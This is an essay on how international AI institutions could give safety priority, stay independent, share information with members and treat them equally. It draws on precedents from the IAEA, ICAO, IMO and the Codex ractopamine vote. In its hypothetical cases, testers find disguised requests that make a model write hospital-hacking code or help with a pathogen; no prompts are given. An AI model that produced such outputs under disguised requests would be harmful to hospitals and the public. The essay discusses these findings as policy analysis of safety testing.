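# Safety, Independence, Transparency and Equality in the Design of International AI Institutions

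## What international AI institutions are and what the four principles ask of them

An international AI institution is a standing body through which several states study, set rules for, check or jointly develop artificial intelligence. A handful exist, most of them new, and governments and researchers have proposed many more. The proposals differ on what the body should do, but four principles recur: it should put safety first, be independent of any single country, show its members what it decides and knows, and treat them as equals. Any government can endorse these principles, but whether an institution follows them depends on practical details such as who votes, who pays and who can read its documents.

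### The parts of an international organisation

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by treaty. It has legal personality, so it can own property, hire staff and make agreements in its own name. The founding treaty sets out the organisation's purposes (its mandate), its organs and how each organ takes decisions. Signing the treaty is usually not enough to bind a state, which must normally also ratify it, often through its parliament. The organisation comes into being only once enough states have ratified the treaty.

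All members sit in an assembly, which typically approves the budget, admits new members and sets general policy. An assembly of 150 delegations is too large to manage daily work, so most treaties add a smaller council or board that makes decisions between sessions. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, drafts documents and carries out the decisions. The organisation is funded by assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, and by voluntary gifts. Donors often restrict their gifts to projects they choose, so even an organisation with a large income can have little control over how it is spent.

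International institutions produce advice, standards or binding rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives advice. It aims to inform policy without prescribing it, and government representatives review its key documents line by line with the scientists, who accept only amendments that fit the underlying scientific report. A standard has no legal force by itself, but it can still strongly influence what states do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states outside its membership follow them because they think doing so serves their own interests. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a stronger means of enforcement, since states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification.

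Binding rules raise the problem of how to check compliance. The least intrusive method is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force go further and examine whether a country has adopted the right regulations, and sometimes whether it enforces them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as checks become more intrusive, and the history of arms control supports this view. Negotiators got verification into the Chemical Weapons Convention after a hard fight, but failed to get it into the Biological Weapons Convention.

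### What such a body could do for AI

The same paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, is the usual starting point for sorting the proposals. It lists eight functions. In science and technology, an institution could support safety research, build consensus on opportunities and risks, develop frontier AI (models at or near the highest current capability), and spread access to it. In regulation, it could set safety standards, help states apply them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as chips and data. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already control some of these inputs through semiconductor export controls, without an international body. Ho and colleagues then group the functions into four model institutions.

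| Model institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Thin research base; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help in applying them, possibly monitoring | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Slow procedures; reluctant states; deciding which systems to cover |
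| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing or buying advanced AI and spreading access | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Joint technical research on safety | CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the ITER fusion project | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from leading laboratories |

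The difficulties in the last column bear directly on the four principles. For example, the commission needs broad geographic representation for its reports to carry weight, but it also needs people who work at the cutting edge, and they live in few countries. The IPCC can manage some of this tension because it draws on a mature discipline: 234 scientists from 66 states wrote the assessment that the paper cites, using 14,000 publications. In 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, which leaves more room for national interests.

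Standard-setting has a similar problem with speed. Wide membership helps where the aim is lasting agreement, but Ho and colleagues accept that a small group of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first. The difficulty comes later, when the group wants other states to accept rules they had no part in writing. One remedy in the paper is to link two of the institutional models, so that states which accept the governance organisation's rules gain access to the collaborative's technology. This gives poorer states a reason to take part, but the institution would then be distributing the same technology whose dangers it exists to contain. Ho and colleagues offer only a partial answer to this, which is a clear mandate and tight security around the AI models.

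### What exists in late 2026

No existing body combines all these functions. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to the commission in the table. National safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, cooperate in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a set of AI Principles and a policy observatory. The Global Partnership on AI, known for its expert reports, now works within the OECD. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is the only treaty organisation designed for AI among these bodies.

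The widest forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. It has no treaty and cannot make rules. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution as the scientific panel. Its first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page puts attendance at 163 national delegations, but Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, spoke of 170 countries.

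The Geneva meeting produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI could help development if countries build capacity and do not merely gain access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can shape the technology, so sustained investment is needed. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four points gives safety precedence over any other aim or mentions frontier models.

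The more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting help to explain why. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. Governments are also the ones that vote in an intergovernmental organisation. Their speeches in Geneva were consistent with this ranking. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal assessment, found that the statements contained very little on where states should deal with AI as a risk to peace and security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention them. The assessment identified universal access to the technology as the area where real commitments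 were most likely.

None of this makes the Dialogue a failure, since two days of speeches among so many states could hardly have produced a treaty. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, attributes the difficulty to the formal equality of states in the forum, which is also the forum's main asset because it gives the results legitimacy.

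The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Dialogue's present mandate includes no further sessions after New York.

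### Four principles as questions about rules

A principle is testable if a reader with the treaty, the rules of procedure and the accounts in hand could say whether the organisation meets it. In that form the four principles become these questions:

- Safety priority: when safety conflicts with another aim of the organisation, such as promoting AI or spreading its benefits, does a rule make safety prevail?
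- Independence: if any one state objects or leaves, including the host and the largest funder, can the organisation still decide and keep working?
- Transparency to members: does every member state have a right to see the decisions, the reasons for them and the information the organisation holds, and do the rules state the limits of that right?
- Sovereign equality: do the rules give every member the same legal standing, whatever its size or power, and do they spell out and justify any difference in votes or seats?

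Much of the official language on AI fails the first question because it does not give safety precedence over other goals, though no one set out to deceive. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "ensuring safety and controllability" as one of six unranked principles, alongside respect for national sovereignty, development goals and open cooperation. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which China hosted in Shanghai, calls for "the right balance between development and security". Balancing the two is a defensible policy, and many developing countries would prefer it, but it lets whoever does the balancing decide each conflict. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety first among four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, but the order of a list does not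 establish a rule of precedence.

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), written before the UN's scientific panel existed, offers another way to give safety priority. It calls for a body modelled on the IPCC that would study AI safety and security and leave every other issue to other forums. Such a body would have no other aim to weigh against safety, but states that care most about access to AI would gain nothing from joining.

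The proposal is also the clearest source for the language of independence. It sets out seven design principles, and the one labelled "independent" calls for a stable funding base that allows "complete analytic independence". Under another principle, the panel should stay out of politics by avoiding any regulatory or policymaking authority. An advisory body can do this, but a body that sets or monitors standards needs authority to do its job, so its independence has to be protected through its voting rules, staffing and choice of host as well as its budget.

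The 2023 proposal, whose co-authors include Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, defines an "impartial" panel as one that protects corporate intellectual property, so that all major actors feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. The secretariat would get more information by limiting what members can see. China's action plan calls for states to share information on AI risks, but its references to transparency are mostly about AI systems and technical standards. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls for publication to the whole world, arguing that science earns trust when outsiders can challenge it. Transparency to members is narrower, because a government can have a right to read a document that the public never sees.

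Sovereign equality is the oldest of the four principles. Article 2 of the UN Charter of 1945 makes it the basis of the organisation, but the Charter also gives five states permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council, so states with equal legal standing have never had equal power in every organ. In its launch text for the Dialogue, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN promises every government "an equal seat" and says that developing countries take part with full standing, "not as observers". China's plan refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty", which protects a state from interference in its domestic affairs but leaves open how many votes it has in international institutions.

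The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, came between the 2023 proposal and the present bodies. It published the final version of its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists that report among the UN's steps, along with the Global Digital Compact and the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. With that resolution, the UN split the work between the panel, where experts assess the evidence, and the Dialogue, where governments meet as equals.

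The principles can also conflict. Suppose an organisation's testers find a short set of instructions that makes a widely used model give working help with a dangerous pathogen. Publishing the result would serve transparency and let every member protect itself, but it would also give the method to anyone who wanted it. Even a confidential notice to 100 governments could leak from any of them. If the secretariat tells only the state where the developer is based, a leak is less likely, but the other members keep using the model without knowing about the flaw, and are no longer treated equally. A rule could reduce the conflict by requiring the organisation to tell all members at once that the model has a serious flaw, and to withhold the instructions until the developer has fixed it. Someone would still have to decide how long the instructions could be withheld if the repair was slow.

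## Giving safety precedence in a mandate

A founding treaty can include safety in three ways. It can list safety among the organisation's aims, tell the organisation to weigh safety against its other aims, or make safety a condition that a project must meet before the other aims count. Only the condition gives safety priority. The difference is easy to miss on paper, but it can change the organisation's decision when a member asks for something both useful and dangerous.

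### One request under three mandates

Suppose a member state asks an international AI institution for computing time and engineers to put a medical model into 400 rural clinics. Many of the clinics have no doctor, and in trials the model diagnosed common illnesses well. The institution's testers then find that a lightly disguised request can get the same model to write working code for breaking into hospital networks.

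If the treaty lists "promoting the use of AI, widening access and ensuring safety" as aims without ranking them, the institution can cite access to approve the request or safety to refuse it. Either decision is lawful, so a member that objects has no rule to appeal to. The outcome will probably depend on who is in office and which governments press hardest.

Under a balance, the treaty requires the institution's council to give "due consideration" to safety. The council cannot ignore the failed test, but it can still approve the project if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risk. A balance has the advantage of also counting the harm of refusing, since some patients in those clinics will die of illnesses that the model would have caught. The problem is that these patients have a government to speak for them, while the harm from approval is uncertain and could fall on hospitals in any country,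 including countries unaware of the project.

A condition could read: "The institution shall not support the deployment of a model until it meets the safety standard in force, and no other aim justifies an exception." The council would then have to refuse support until the developer had fixed the weakness and the model had passed a new test. The institution could still consider the clinics' needs when deciding what to do next, such as whether to pay for the repair.

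Under a safety condition, the people who write the standard still have to weigh risks against benefits to decide how much risk counts as a fail. But they do this before anyone knows which state or company will gain from the decision. The drawback is that the standard may fit unforeseen cases badly.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a treaty proposal from a Canadian think tank, sets out such a standard in four tiers. AI systems with negligible risk to global public safety need no coordinated rules. Systems with manageable risk need a licence, which could require outside safety evaluations and protection against theft. Where the risk is higher but still tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that competing companies and countries don't neglect safety. Nobody may develop a system in the top tier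 until safety measures bring its risk down.

The proposal's top tier is a condition, but the rest mixes different forms. The convention's objective lists safety alongside other goals, calling for "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI. The safety protocol includes a balancing principle, that the world should accept global risks only where global benefits justify them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to negotiate this protocol early but deny that it should take precedence over other areas of cooperation.

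### The IAEA's double aim

The IAEA Statute, opened for signature in 1956, also contains all three forms. Article II gives the Agency two objectives. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. Protection against accidents comes under Article III rather than the objectives. Setting safety standards is one of seven functions listed there, alongside encouraging research and training scientists.

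When a member asks for help with a nuclear project, the Board of Governors must give "due consideration" to the proposed health and safety standards, but also to the project's usefulness, the fair distribution of materials and the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves the project, the member must promise not to use the help for military ends and must accept safeguards, which are the Agency's checks against diversion of material to weapons. Shipments must meet the applicable safety standards, and the Agency's review of a reactor's design also covers compliance with those standards.

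These conditions apply only to projects that the Agency supports and to other activities for which states request them. A country that builds a reactor with its own money and engineers can stay outside the Statute's safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but those are checks against bombs and do little to prevent accidents.

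### Rules that give the words effect

In the clinic case the testers found a flaw, but the evidence will often be less conclusive, and the decision will then depend on who has the burden of proof. If the institution must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer has a reason to share little, since it holds most of the evidence. Politico reported in April 2024 that many AI companies had not given government testers access to their most advanced models before release. Requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe gives it a reason to grant that access.

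No test can prove that a model will never do harm, so the standard has to set how much proof is enough. For nuclear plants, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite a typical requirement that the chance of severe core damage be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. There is no equally settled way to calculate the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a catastrophe. In practice, "proven safe" is likely to mean that the model passed a set of named tests, which a dangerous model could also pass.

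A default rule determines what happens when evidence is missing or inconclusive. The developer of the clinic model might refuse a second test, or two laboratories might disagree about the result. If requests go through automatically after 90 days, the applicant gains from delay. Giving safety priority requires that no project go ahead without a certificate. Under that rule, however, any state that can slow the testers down can block a project without giving a reason, so the testers should have a deadline to deliver a result and explain it.

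A mandate also needs a default for projects already under way. When IAEA inspectors find a breach in a project, the Board calls on the state to correct it. If the state fails to do so "within a reasonable time", the Board may suspend assistance to the project. This procedure does not automatically halt the project in the meantime.

The inspectors cannot stop a project themselves. They have a right of access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people, but they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board normally decides by simple majority. A treaty could instead let the safety organ suspend a project at once and leave it to the political organ to lift the suspension. A government that wanted to continue its project would then have to win a vote to restart it, rather than just have enough allies to prevent a majority from stopping it.

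A safety organ with this power will sometimes stop harmless projects, partly because its staff are more likely to be blamed for an accident than for a benefit that never came, so there is a case for letting someone overrule it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would bar states from allowing unacceptably dangerous systems "unless authorized to do so by the international community". The clause doesn't specify who would grant the authorisation, but it would presumably be the council they also propose for key political decisions. If a bare majority on such a council could authorise anything, safety would again be balanced against other aims instead of being a condition. Requiring a larger majority, written reasons and an expiry date would make exceptions harder to get.

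A council that can't grant an exception might try to lower the standard instead, so it matters a lot where the precedence rule is written. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference, where all members sit, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. An AI treaty could protect its precedence rule in the same way and set an easier procedure for changing the technical tests, which need frequent updating.

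### Promoting and policing the same technology

Even with good rules, an organisation that spreads a technology has a reason to find it safe, because refusals make its programmes look like failures. Three of the IAEA's six departments work mainly on promotion. In 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, the Agency devoted 8.9 percent of its regular budget of €352 million to making nuclear plants secure from accidents. These figures don't prove that promotion crowded out safety, since national regulators have most of the responsibility for reactors. But by its own account, the Agency stepped up its safety work after Chernobyl in 1986 and again after Fukushima.

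The United States dealt with the same conflict by splitting an agency in two. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear industry and also license its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics were arguing that the commission was lax about reactor safety because it wanted the industry to grow. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, development and weapons work to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

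The split freed the people who licensed reactors from responsibility for the industry's growth. Their habits did not change immediately, since many of the regulatory staff came from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator.

Separation also had drawbacks. The national laboratories went to the development side, so the regulator depended on them for much of its research. A regulator with no responsibility for energy supply also has little to lose from delay, which its opponents have complained about for decades. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress brought some concern for the benefits back into the regulator's mandate. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would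 not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

Separating safety regulation from assistance would also deprive an international body of leverage. The IAEA can insist on safety measures in the projects it supports because it can cut off assistance and take back the materials. A body that only enforced safety rules would have no assistance to withdraw. For AI, this would weaken the bargain in which states accept safety rules in return for access to the technology, unless a treaty tied the two bodies together. A compromise would be a safety organ inside the larger institution, with its own head, a protected budget and the power to suspend projects. This would keep the bargain but expose the safety organ to pressure from the rest of the institution, so the treaty would have to set out its protections.

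### Changing names and themes

The history of the national AI safety institutes shows how fast a mandate can change without such protection. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described all three as having a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They could test a model but could not legally stop its release.

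In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. Observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would no longer deal with algorithmic bias or freedom of speech, and the government confirmed that these were outside its focus.

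The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that the department would evaluate AI systems and look for vulnerabilities. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

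Carvao (2025) read the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents it more favourably, as the same core mission under a new name. Both readings have some merit. The old institute already tested for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the new one would focus on "demonstrable risks" of the same kinds. But "demonstrable", taken literally, means that a risk has to be shown before the centre gives it attention. This is awkward for dangers such as loss of human control, where the aim is to act before there is a demonstration.

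The centre changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump had by then told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Who directs the centre's work matters more than its name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House. A White House official justified the plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

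By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding, now $10 million a year. Either way, an informal reporting line can change whom a safety body answers to without changing its written mandate.

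The international summits moved in a similar direction. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that singled out the risks of frontier models. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and wanted more attention to innovation. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, presented it as the first of the series in the Global South, and wanted to show practical results. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of its seven themes. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues had noted that people working on AI policy in India cared most about health, education and agriculture, though they accepted that safety was relevant. They had also noted that a broader agenda might appeal to developing countries.

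Critics saw a loss of urgency, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. US Vice President JD Vance objected from the other side, arguing there that growth should come before safety. The change was not uniform, since Australia announced a new body called the AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Safety received less attention once it went from being the subject of the meeting to one of several topics, but it did not lose a legal priority, because the Bletchley declaration had no rule that safety prevails over other aims.

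### Whether safety-first rules keep poorer states out

Many developing countries have a further reason to prefer the newer agenda. A rule that blocks unsafe projects can also be a respectable excuse for keeping technology from these countries. The gap in access is already wide. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. Rich states have most of the laboratories that can design and run the tests, so a health ministry with no AI specialists might be unable to meet a burden of proof that a large American company can.

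The rules may also bind only countries that need the institution's help. In the clinic case, the country where the developer is based could deploy the same model in its own hospitals without asking the institution. The IAEA Statute has this imbalance because its safety conditions come with the Agency's assistance, and the most advanced nuclear states needed little of it.

The usual reply is that unsafe systems harm poorer states too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that severe AI risks can cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens without other governments' cooperation. An attack on hospital networks could also do more lasting damage in a country with few hospitals and few people who can repair the systems. This is a good reason for a poorer state to want the clinic model fixed before its clinics use it, but it doesn't justify a rule that holds back those clinics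 while hospitals elsewhere use the flawed version.

A fairer rule would apply the same standard to every member's deployments, including those that need no outside help. The institution could pay for testing and repairs where the applicant can't, and if it refused an application, it would have to name the failed test and what would count as passing it. The IAEA Statute also usefully limits reviewers to judging a reactor design on military use, health and safety standards, and whether safeguards will work. With a similar limit, an AI institution could turn down the clinics because of the hacking flaw, but not to protect a company's market or to punish their government.

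## Turning safety evidence into common standards

An institution can fairly refuse a project for failing a safety test only if its members have agreed on the test. That agreement is a standard. To create and enforce one, researchers collect evidence of a danger, a committee drafts a requirement, states adopt it and write it into national law, and auditors check compliance. The requirement can become weaker at each step, often through changes that seem reasonable to the people making them.

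### From evidence to audit

Suppose testers send 1,000 disguised requests to the medical model that can write code for breaking into hospital networks. They get working attack code 40 times and recommend a limit of one in 1,000. The count of 40 depends on how hard they tried and how much access the developer gave them. With two days instead of two months, they might have found only five cases, and the model would have looked safer than it was.

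A drafting committee then has to agree on the limit. Large firms dominate such committees, while civil society and developing countries often lack the means to take part, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A committee would struggle without the firms because they know the technology best. But a delegate whose employer's model fails ten times in 1,000 has a reason to argue that it is too early to set any number, and the committee may replace "one in 1,000" with "an appropriately low rate".

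Outsiders may never learn when the number was removed. Confidentiality requirements apply to all of Europe's ongoing AI standards projects, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public can comment on each draft before final adoption, but by then the main compromises are in the text.

A committee can also keep the wording and change its status. ICAO requires a state to notify it when the state departs from a standard, but only urges it to do so for a recommended practice, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. Making the hacking limit a recommended practice would let a state ignore it without telling anyone.

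National laws also differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the governments it compared address the same four functions and draw on the same few international texts. They differ on nearly everything else, including which models their rules cover. Of the 17 that define this class of models, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A model could therefore be subject to the hacking limit in one country but not in another, even if both had adopted the same standard.

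Finally, an auditor can either rerun the test or check that the company has a procedure for testing. Checking the procedure is cheaper and needs no access to the model, but a company with excellent paperwork could pass even if its model failed 40 times in 1,000.

### Votes, silence and consensus

Procedures for adopting a standard differ a lot in how they treat countries that never reply. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, two-thirds of the Council must vote for a standard. It then takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. For years the Council had 36 seats, so 24 votes could set a standard for more than 190 countries. Amendments that broaden the Council's membership have now entered into force, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance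 of global aviation*.

A state that finds it impracticable to comply can opt out by notifying ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. It must do so immediately or, for an amendment, within 60 days of adoption. When the Council amended several annexes in March 2020, ICAO asked states to report any differences, and the EU had to deal with those in areas covered by its own law, according to EU Monitor. Other governments can learn from these notices where a country departs from the standards, and can refuse its flights if the differences look dangerous.

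The International Maritime Organization (IMO) amends most of its technical ship safety rules by tacit acceptance, which counts a country's silence as consent. Amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) had needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough, according to IMO's *Conventions* page. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical parts takes effect unless more than one-third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within two years. IMO's safety committee can change that period by a two-thirds vote, but not to less than one year, according to the treaty text on i-law. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

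The tonnage rule protects the states whose ships bear most of the cost. An AI treaty that counted computing power in the same way would probably let one or two countries block any amendment. Tacit acceptance can also bind small governments to amendments that their ministries lack the staff to read. Abashidze (2025) critically examines tacit acceptance as a matter of international law in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*.

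Under consensus, a chair declares a text adopted once nobody maintains an objection. This gives the text wide support, but a few determined states can block a standard or demand a weaker one in exchange for not objecting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) seeks consensus in its committees and then holds a ballot. A standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating national bodies are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

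Suppose a treaty has 150 members, and 80 approve an amendment, 10 object and 60 never answer. The amendment fails under the old maritime rule, which required 100 acceptances. It passes under tacit acceptance, because blocking it would have taken objections from 51 members or from members with half the tonnage. It also passes under the aviation rule if the Council has voted for it, and the 10 objectors can report differences. It fails under consensus unless the 10 drop their objections.

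### The ractopamine vote

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of the UN's food and health agencies, normally decides by consensus but can vote if that fails. Its standards are not binding in themselves. But since 1994, national measures based on them have been presumed to comply with trade law under World Trade Organization agreements. A country that bans food meeting a Codex limit may therefore have to defend the ban in a trade dispute.

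Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, an independent group that advises Codex, reviewed it in 2004, 2006 and 2010, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012). *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that the committee's draft residue limits reached the last of eight approval steps in 2008 and were still there in 2012. An informal group of 11 members, including the United States, the EU, China and Brazil, looked for a solution but did not reach consensus, according to the 2011 session report reproduced by the University of Reading.

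When the Commission met in Rome in July 2012, countries' positions had not changed, and Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), by the American delegation, reports that the EU requested a secret ballot and got it by 92 votes to 41, and that delegates then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits and adopted them by 69 to 67. UN News (2012) also reported seven abstentions. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney.

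The United States argued that experts had settled the scientific questions about these limits, and that most of the opposition came from consumer concerns outside the science. It worried that expert evaluation would become pointless if a bloc could stop a standard on such grounds. A dispute at the same session over another veterinary drug, zilpaterol, supported this worry. Opponents of evaluating zilpaterol argued that the work would be wasted because the EU would block any limit. The Commission put the drug on the list for evaluation after a legal adviser stressed the need for predictable procedures.

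The EU also objected on scientific grounds. Its food safety authority had reviewed the same expert study and concluded that the data were insufficient for setting any limit. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) argued that risks to human health could therefore not be ruled out. Since 1996, the EU had banned growth promoters and imports of meat from animals treated with them. China, India and Russia also opposed the standard, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012). In later conclusions, the Council called consensus a fundamental principle of Codex and regretted that a margin of two votes had decided the matter.

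Trade interests were strong on both sides. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes import bans easier to challenge. The EU had such a ban to defend. Experts supplied the numbers, but states decided by secret ballot whether to adopt them as a standard, so nobody can check how closely the votes followed trade interests.

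This disagreement was about the burden of proof as well as science and politics. Two expert bodies looked at the same evidence and differed on how much was enough. AI standards are likely to have this problem more often, since the science of testing models is much younger than food toxicology.

Requiring a two-thirds majority, or 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, would have avoided the narrow result but left the decision open. Draft limits for a growth hormone used in dairy cows had already been stuck at the final step since 1995. Even the American delegation, which was on the winning side, said that votes on standards should be a rare exception. The EU and eight other countries formally recorded reservations.

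### Certifying states instead of companies

Some proposals for AI would deliberately tie standards to trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave national regulators to deal with companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal excludes AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

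Trager and colleagues, for example, sketch a licensing system that certified states would run. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a frontier model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic calculations). AI firms and large data centres would need licences too, and the data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects.

Certified states would enforce certification by refusing to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. In the strongest version, a state must put these restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. This addresses a common weakness of treaties: punishing a violator burdens the states that do it, and each government waits for another to act. With the penalties already in law, states would have to act to avoid applying them.

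Trager and colleagues point to successes in other fields. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Better aircraft also explain some of the fall in accidents, and the compliance rate doesn't measure how much money laundering stopped. Still, both cases suggest that states will change their rules to keep access to markets.

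A country that wants to sell AI products abroad has the strongest incentives. A leading AI state also gets some protection for its industry's secrets, because its own regulator inspects its companies. A country that can't afford a specialised regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

The case is harder for a country that mainly buys AI. If it gets nearly all its models from one large state that refuses certification, the strongest version would require it to cut off that supplier to earn its own certificate, and many governments would rather stay out. The scheme therefore depends on the big suppliers joining early and staying in. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, other states could follow one after another, or only a weaker agreement could remain.

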